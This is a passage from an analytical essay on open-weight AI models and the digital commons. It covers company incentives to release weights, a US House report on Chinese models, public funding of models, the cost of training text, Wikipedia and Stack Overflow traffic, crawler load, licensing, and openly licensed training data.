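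The figures of three or four months are for the best open-weight model, which in practice comes from a company. Fully open models are further behind. When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it compared the model with an Alibaba model of the same size from that April, and said it had narrowed but not closed the gap. Apertus was roughly level with Meta's 2024 models. Tan, Vincent and colleagues favour public models in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (2026), but call the current quality of a large European project's models "unremarkable" beside those of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The best fully open models were therefore probably a year or more behind the leading closed models in late 2025.

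A shortage of chips for the final run doesn't fully explain why Apertus is far less capable than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the same amount of computing achieves more. Moonshot could also draw on more experiments and more training after the first stage.

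### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

A company that gives away its model's weights loses some of the fees it could have charged for using the model. Habibi (2025) weighs this loss against the benefit of having outsiders improve the technology in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. A company with many products that could use a language model benefits when researchers elsewhere find ways to make such models faster or better.

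An example with invented numbers shows how the balance between releasing a model and keeping it closed depends on a company's size. If the company releases the model, outsiders' improvements could add up to $100 million to the value of all the products that use it. Outsiders contribute in proportion to their share of those products, and the company's gain depends on its own share. Preparing the release costs $5 million. If the company kept the model closed, it could charge the outsiders up to $20 million, also in proportion to their share.

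| Company's share of the products | Gain from outsiders' work | Fees given up | Net result of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.75 million | $19 million | −$19.25 million |
| 40% | $24 million | $12 million | +$7 million |
| 95% | $4.75 million | $1 million | −$1.25 million |

A small company has few products to improve, while a dominant company has few outsiders to learn from. Habibi's full model likewise predicts that companies between these extremes are the most likely to release their weights. He argues that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group because language models have so many uses.

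His data also show that companies share less when they are ahead. If a new model scored 10 points higher than the best open one on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to release it. Large technology companies were about 20 percent more likely to release a model than other businesses, all else equal.

Moonshot fits this only in part. It is a young company without a large family of products, so the theory suggests that it should charge for access. It did so for twelve days before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its price was half that of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. But Moonshot has no lead over the best closed models to protect, and publishing weights also lets it reach foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in China.

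Meta fits better. It released its Llama models for years, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said wider use would make Llama better. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last of the family. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark but did not release its weights. Epoch AI gave it a score of 155, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same month. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but Meta stopped sharing its weights at about the time it had a better model to sell than the open ones.

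Alibaba has held back some of its stronger models too, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, but still publishes others. OpenAI became more open in August 2025, when it released two models under the Apache licence, though it kept its best ones closed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as a question of economics more than of ability. This seems right for companies' models, since a company can decide at any time not to release its next set of weights.

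### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives warned American companies about depending on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months studying how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used these models. Their Republican chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing it.

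The companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb ran its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

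The committees accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. They also said that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help these developers bear heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

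Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI models in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. When the inquiry reached DoorDash in August, Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called it politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

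The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides, though it depends on Alibaba for the next version. The committees accept that using American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, because nobody can rule it out by inspecting the model's weights.

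The committees also warned that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks, and that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The second danger comes from releasing a model's weights, so it would also apply to the American models the chairmen want. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the committees' report.

### Fine-tuning, compression and llama.cpp

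Once a company has released its weights, people with ordinary computers can contribute again. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular job, such as answering questions in Javanese. A common method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. In a square grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights there are nearly 16.8 million numbers. The correction can consist of two strips of 4,096 by 8, which the software multiplies together to get an adjustment for every weight in the grid:

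2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to train, or 256 times fewer

Compression makes models easier to run. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, but rounding it to 4 bits often reduces the model's performance only slightly. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16 and fits on a good laptop.

The programmer Georgi Gerganov started the open-source program llama.cpp in March 2023 to run open models without a data centre. Someone whose graphics card runs slowly can write faster code for it, and someone else can add support for a new model. As with Linux drivers, contributors can write many of these pieces separately and test them on equipment they already own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming card matched the best closed models from a year earlier or less, so llama.cpp has had plenty of useful models to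 run.

However, the strongest open models are too large for home computers. Even at 4 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model such as Mistral Large 4 takes up 500 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of 20 gaming graphics cards.

A Meta developer told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama and its offshoots 650 million times and published about 60,000 fine-tuned versions. Those figures overstate how much of a community there is. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research that found that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face get 99 percent of the downloads, and that people gather around a new model, then leave for the next one. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said that many open AI projects disappear after a month or two. Linux, by contrast, has kept some of its contributors for decades because each release builds on the last.

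### Whether improvements flow back

When someone fixes a Linux driver, the maintainer can add the fix to the kernel, and every later release will include it. Changes made by fine-tuning a model's weights can't be carried forward in the same way. Developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned versions, though different people's changes may interfere with each other. If a company trains its next model from random weights, none of the earlier weight changes will work on it.

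Developers of open models do get other things back, including data, test results and ideas. BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, published a set of examples for fine-tuning, and within three months other developers had used it on more than 130 models. Outside researchers discovered that certain rare tokens make models fail in strange ways, and the cause was easier to confirm in models whose training text was public. A developer at Ai2 told Linåker and colleagues that the institute had improved its own models by building on this discovery.

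Influence can also depend on personal contacts. AI Singapore, which adapts models to South-East Asian languages, talked privately with Meta's Llama team and built one version of its SEA-LION model jointly with Google. A hobbyist who improves a model's Javanese can publish her version, but she has no such access, nor a mailing list where the base model's developers are expected to answer her.

Users' reactions are especially hard for developers of open models to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how people use their models and where the answers fail. Airbnb uses Alibaba's model to communicate with customers on servers that Alibaba doesn't control, which is part of the appeal for Airbnb. Tan and colleagues argue that when a model is open, this kind of information gets stuck in many separate places. Interconnects suggests that closed companies could gain a clear technical lead by training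 directly on user feedback. If so, open-weight models would fall behind because of the same privacy that makes them attractive.

### The case for public funding

Tan and colleagues conclude that open source cannot make AI widely available without public money. They argue that even when a model's weights are free, people must pay for the computing power needed to use them. They want governments to help fund training, running the models and collecting feedback, through institutions that answer to the public.

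Companies already give away better models than any public project has made, which could suggest that the market is working. Tan and colleagues answer that a company can change its mind about giving models away, as Meta appears to have done. They also note that Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month in early 2026, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for a similar-sized OLMo. Their best counterexample to companies' lead is LAION, a nonprofit that trained on a public supercomputer in Germany. Its model for matching sounds with descriptions had 14 million downloads a month, but it is much smaller and more specialised, so it doesn't show that a public project could lead in general models.

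Several governments have provided computing time. OpenGPT-X used 800,000 hours on graphics chips to train a model called Teuken-7B, plus more for experiments. The largest European effort, OpenEuroLLM, joins 20 institutions and has more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers. If every chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent of its top speed, that would allow:

10,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

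This is more than twice what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5's final training run. But if final runs take 10 to 23 percent of the total, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu compared, OpenEuroLLM has enough for a final run only about a quarter to a half the size of Kimi's. Some of its chips are also slower than an H100. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the whole allocation is worth about $20 million, a ninth of what Z.ai spent on computing for research and training in half a year. Colossus 2, at the size Epoch AI projected for 2026, could supply the same number of chip-hours in one working day.

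Cost is therefore a weaker objection to models like Kimi K2.5 than to the most expensive closed ones. A rich country could easily pay for several programmes the size of OpenEuroLLM, but matching Anthropic's spending would cost billions of dollars a year. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that if the public paid to run open models, Meta and other companies that build products on them would also benefit.

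Government-funded projects have also been slow. The founders of OpenGPT-X began writing their grant proposal in 2021, when the aim was an open version of GPT-3. The project released Teuken-7B in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. A grant that fixes each partner's task at the start is poorly suited to language models because the field has changed so quickly.

State control is a harder objection to answer. A ministry that pays for a model may want to influence the model's answers about the ministry, and the House committees' complaints about Chinese developers are partly about state money. Tan and colleagues reply that public funding does not require a government laboratory. They cite the European Research Council and the physics laboratory CERN as public bodies that have resisted political capture, and they favour several countries sharing control. Dividing the money among independent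 projects would also make it harder for one government to interfere. However, Europe has tried a similar approach, with separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish and other languages, and Tan and colleagues themselves say that none of these projects had enough computing power to reach the frontier.

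## What AI companies take from the commons and what they return

Nearly every large language model starts from text that its developers did not write. Much of it comes through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, filtered pages from Common Crawl supplied 60 percent of the training text. Wikipedia supplied only 3 percent, but OpenAI valued it enough to train on it more than three times, while using less than half of the Common Crawl pages. The Pile, a training dataset from EleutherAI, drew about 8 percent of its text from code on GitHub and 5 percent from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

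Only some of the text that AI companies train on belongs to a commons. Wikipedia's articles, Stack Overflow's answers and open-source code carry licences that let anyone reuse them on certain terms. Most web pages have no such licence, so people can read them but generally can't republish them. AI developers have mostly collected both kinds in the same way.

### The cost of writing the training text

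Developers have paid almost nothing for most of their text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to hire people to write it from scratch. They examined 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and considered only how much text each one used. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, with no time for thought or research, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

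$3.85 ÷ (30 words × 60 minutes) ≈ $0.0021 a word

A trillion words would therefore cost about $2.1 billion. For every model in the study, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each token is counted as a word, the text would cost about $32 billion, nearly 6,000 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training. Tokens are usually shorter than words, so the true ratio is probably lower, but the text would still cost far more than the training.

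The assumed pay is deliberately low. At this rate, the 40 million words of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, or 80 cents a word. English Wikipedia's roughly five billion words would cost only $11 million at the assumed rate.

Kandpal and Raffel's figures are good evidence that an enormous amount of work went into the text, but weaker evidence of what anyone is owed. They measure the cost of writing everything again, which no developer needed to do. Many of the writers had already received wages, advertising income or the pleasure of helping. An editor who had written 10,000 words of Wikipedia would get about $21 for each model trained on them. Under Benkler's reward equation, such a small payment might discourage her.

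Paying everyone would also favour the largest companies. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train models. The cost was more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of them, and at three it exceeded the whole year's revenue. A volunteer project could not pay at all. Royalties would spread the cost over time, but most web pages don't record their author in a form that software can read, and nobody can reliably calculate how much a particular text contributed to a model's answer.

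### What copying can use up

Text is nonrival, so training a model on an encyclopedia article does not use the article up. But the people who write such articles need readers, recognition and working servers, and AI companies can leave them with less of all three.

The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month. About 7.7 million people donate in a year, equal to 0.51 percent of those readers, and about 273,000 edit, or 0.02 percent. If a tenth of the readers stopped visiting and the rest behaved as before, Wikipedia would lose about 770,000 donors and 27,000 editors. The real loss might be smaller, since someone who only wants to check a date is unlikely to become an editor.

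Search engines also copy websites, but they used to send many readers back. Google collected six pages for every visitor it sent to a website in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025, according to data from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a paper commissioned by Wikimedia's Swiss chapter. Anthropic collected nearly 50,000 pages per visitor, according to Cloudflare figures cited in *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026). These ratios probably overstate the imbalance, because they count pages collected for training, and some visits from apps don't show where the reader came from.

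### Wikipedia's missing readers

According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, human page views on Wikipedia were about 8 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and 11.7 percent lower in the first five months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the fewest in any month since Wikimedia began collecting these figures in 2015.

Google seems to account for most of Wikipedia's lost traffic, since visits from Google fell by about as much as total visits did. Search engines supplied 48 percent of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2022 and 36 percent in 2025. But the same pattern would appear if people had switched from Google to ChatGPT or TikTok.

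Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate how Wikipedia's traffic is affected by the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Google launched them in the United States in 2024, so they affected the English edition much more than editions in other languages. Search traffic to the English edition then fell relative to the others, by about 5 percent according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Southern notes that Google disputes how the study measures referrals.

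The effect on people who saw the summaries was larger than that average. Many of the English edition's readers live outside the United States, Google showed summaries for only some searches, and the data included other search engines. If a quarter of search visits had been exposed to summaries, a 5 percent fall overall would mean a 20 percent fall among those visits. The comparison also leaves out anything that reduced traffic to all editions equally, such as a general move to chatbots.

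Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, thinks that AI is "an accelerant, not the fire". He points out that views of Wikimedia's sites fell by 9 percent between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion a year, while the number of internet users grew by 83 percent. New registrations fell by 36 percent. He believes young people would rather scroll through short content than search for articles.

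The fall in registrations supports him, since much of it came before ChatGPT, but the page views support him less. If they fell by 8 percent in 2025 alone, there must have been about 192 billion the year before, so nearly all of the nine-year decline happened in the final year. The two figures may not cover the same sites, though, and bots make both less reliable. In 2025 the foundation discovered that many apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil, came from bots designed to avoid detection. If similar bots went unnoticed in earlier years, part of the decline reflects better bot detection rather than fewer human visits.

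### Crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

A crawler is a bot that visits web pages and copies them. The bandwidth that Wikimedia uses has grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots, according to Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. They work for the foundation and report that bots make up 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. By this measure, an average bot view produces about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one:

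(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages at seven centres around the world. When a pope is elected, millions of people want the same article, and a nearby centre can usually send them a stored copy. Crawlers also request obscure pages that nobody has opened for months, and only the main data centres can supply those.

Heavy crawling leaves Wikimedia with less spare capacity for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, according to a foundation post that The Living Library reprinted.

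The number of bot views has not risen steadily:

| Monthly page views by bots | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bots that identify themselves | 5.9 billion (October 2023) | 3.5 billion (March 2026) |
| Bots that do not | 0.9 billion (average when tracking began in 2021) | 4.5 billion (September 2025) |

The Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion bot views in 2025. Both groups have declined from their peaks, but Tarkowski and Valdelli say their combined share, about 35 percent, is still growing. That share can grow because human traffic has been shrinking too.

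Wikimedia may be partly responsible for the load. A reader commenting on the foundation's post in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, suggested that the foundation's own failings had contributed, alongside irresponsible crawlers. Poor site design can make crawling worse. In *Managing bots on your CKAN sites?*, the operator of an open-data website explains that its search filters generated almost endless links, which caused more trouble than rogue bots did. However, Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when it offers its content as bulk downloads.

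The extra bandwidth does not seriously threaten Wikimedia's finances. The foundation spends so little on internet hosting that a 50 percent rise in the bill would add less than 1 percent to its budget. Paying engineers to keep blocking crawlers probably costs more. Smaller projects are more vulnerable. Tarkowski and Valdelli describe repeated outages at the open-source projects KDE, GNOME and Fedora, and a scraping attack on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, from 100,000 internet addresses in a week.

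### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Programmers once posted more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow. By early 2025 the number had fallen by over 75 percent from its late-2022 level, and in December 2025 it was below 4,000, according to the site's public data.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated the 25 percent fall by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese. ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China, whereas a worldwide change in programmers' habits should have affected all the sites. They also compared Stack Overflow with mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were poor at advanced mathematics.

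Questions on Stack Overflow had been declining for years before ChatGPT, apart from a rise early in the pandemic. Many common questions already had answers, and moderators were quick to close duplicates, which put off newcomers much as reverts did on Wikipedia. The comparison sites help rule out causes that affected programmers everywhere, but not a problem specific to Stack Overflow that worsened in late 2022. The 25 percent estimate also covers only the first six months. No comparable study measures how much of the much larger fall since then is due to AI, though better coding tools are the most plausible cause.

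Programmers benefit from getting instant answers from an AI tool, and losing repeated questions about the same error message does no harm. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in the average quality of posts on Stack Overflow, so the site was losing good questions as well as bad ones. An answer in a private chat doesn't help the next person with the same problem, and developers can't train later models on it unless they have access to the chat.

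Tarkowski and Valdelli warn that Wikipedia could decline as Stack Overflow has. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Wikipedia editors can improve an article without waiting for a reader to ask. On Stack Overflow, a question is itself a contribution, and nobody writes an answer without one. The number of active Wikipedia editors held up into the early 2020s despite years of competition from Google's summaries.

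### Enclosure without fences

Williams's *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* compares AI companies to English landowners. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners turned shared fields into private property, and villagers lost their rights to graze animals and gather firewood. Williams argues that these commons did not collapse through overuse, as Hardin's story would suggest, but that the rich took them. AI could do something similar to science and other shared knowledge in two ways:

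- Companies turn text that many people wrote into products that they own.
- Floods of AI-generated papers and patches wear out the people who review contributions, so the community that maintains the commons breaks down.

Unlike the landowners who excluded villagers, AI companies exclude nobody when they train a model, and Williams accepts that in a narrow sense the existing commons remains untouched. He also concedes that AI gives something back, including new mathematical results, and considers comparing AI companies to fertiliser sellers. He objects that researchers mostly work for reasons other than profit, while the companies hope to make fortunes and return very little.

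The first part of the argument is weaker than the second. Williams relies on Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of the cost of replacing training text to conclude that the text provides most of a model's value. But that cost doesn't show how much of the value the text created, since the chips and engineers are necessary too. The second part has better evidence from curl and the Linux kernel, where maintainers and reviewers have struggled with large numbers of submissions, and from Stack Overflow, where the number of new questions has fallen by more than half. These cases don't yet show that the same will happen in science.

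### Five open questions

Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, are more cautious. After a workshop at the European Commission's research centre, 24 researchers, officials and people from organisations such as Wikimedia and Mozilla listed five problems:

1. **Supply.** People who ask chatbots may stop contributing to public sites, which would also deprive developers of new training text.
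2. **Closure.** Website owners who block AI crawlers may shut out researchers and archives too. Some companies already claim exclusive rights to use digitised books that are in the public domain.
3. **Consent.** Existing licences and technical standards don't let people allow one use of their work, such as web search, and refuse another, such as training.
4. **Synthetic content.** AI-generated text may fill shared collections with errors, and models trained on too much of it may become repetitive and less capable.
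5. **Costs.** Nobody has settled who should pay for the servers and energy that crawlers use, or whom to pay when thousands of people made a collection together.

Noroozian and colleagues also see benefits, since AI can translate articles and describe items in large archives that nobody has had time to catalogue.

### The case that training is a permitted use

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles for any purpose, including profit, if they give credit and publish adapted versions on the same terms. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that, by the original logic of free knowledge, models that serve hundreds of millions of people should count as a success.

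Companies don't always give credit, but it is uncertain whether they have to. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that wrote the licence, says the licence's conditions apply only where copyright law would require permission. Copyright protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Other courts may decide differently. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to authors and publishers who held copyrights, rather than to a commons.

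Kandpal and Raffel present a moral version of this view. A programmer may earn a promotion by using what she learned from a blog post about the Rust language, and nobody thinks she owes the blogger a share of her raise. The analogy explains why learning from a text doesn't ordinarily create a debt. It fits AI companies less well, because the programmer visited the blog and cannot replace it for millions of other readers.

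Models can also bring knowledge to people whom volunteers have not reached. Bengali has about 230 million speakers, but its Wikipedia has only 150,000 articles, according to Henner. A chatbot can explain an English article in Bengali. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people already consume Wikipedia's content, mostly through other companies' products. This is a rough guess, because the foundation took 90 percent of all internet users, based on Google's share of searches.

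AI companies have a strong case that a free licence permits them to copy text, but it gives no one a right to unlimited downloads from a particular charity's servers.

### Selling faster access

Wikimedia began selling a service called Enterprise in 2021, with Google as its first customer. Companies pay for fast, reliable access to its content, including a copy of each edition that is updated every hour and a live stream of changes. The articles remain free. In January 2026, *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* for the first time named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

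The financial terms are secret, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, so outsiders can't tell whether the fees cover the cost of crawling or make up for lost donations. The fees also can't replace lost editors. *Mining the commons* argues that the deals look "uncomfortably close to enclosure". That seems too harsh while everyone else can still read and download the same articles, but Wikimedia would find it harder to criticise its largest customers if it came to depend on them.

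### Blocking crawlers and stating preferences

A website can list the pages it doesn't want crawlers to visit in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore the file, disguise their identity or evade limits on download speed. Several teams at one large company may also collect the same data without knowing about each other.

Stronger tools can block suspicious visitors or make their browsers solve a small puzzle first. They protect servers but also hinder archives, researchers and Wikipedia editors checking a source. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that in about a year website owners had restricted more than a quarter of the most important, actively maintained sources in one widely used training dataset. Companies that copied those pages earlier still have them, so the restrictions most affect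 newcomers, including volunteers who want to train a model.

New signals would let website owners state more specific preferences about AI use. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing a way to express them. Creative Commons has proposed signals that owners could use to ask AI developers to give credit, contribute money or other support, or keep their models open. Like robots.txt, such signals work only if developers respect them or a law requires it, but they could reduce uncertainty for companies that want to behave well.

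### Models trained on openly licensed text

Developers can also use only text whose authors have already allowed reuse. Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues released the Common Pile in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and open code.

To test the Common Pile, researchers trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which took similar amounts of computing to train. They did well on tests of knowledge and programming but less well on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies.

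OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that it would be "impossible" to train the leading models without copyrighted material. Comma shows that a useful model needs far less unlicensed text than developers had assumed, but it doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim. Comma is comparable to Llama 1 and 2, which date from 2023, and much better small models existed by the time it came out, some of them trained on more than ten times as much text.

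An open dataset gives small groups material they can share without worrying about permission, but it sends no readers back to the sites it came from. It also depends on people continuing to publish. Programmers will need answers about software that does not exist yet, and a future Common Pile can include those answers only if someone posts them publicly.
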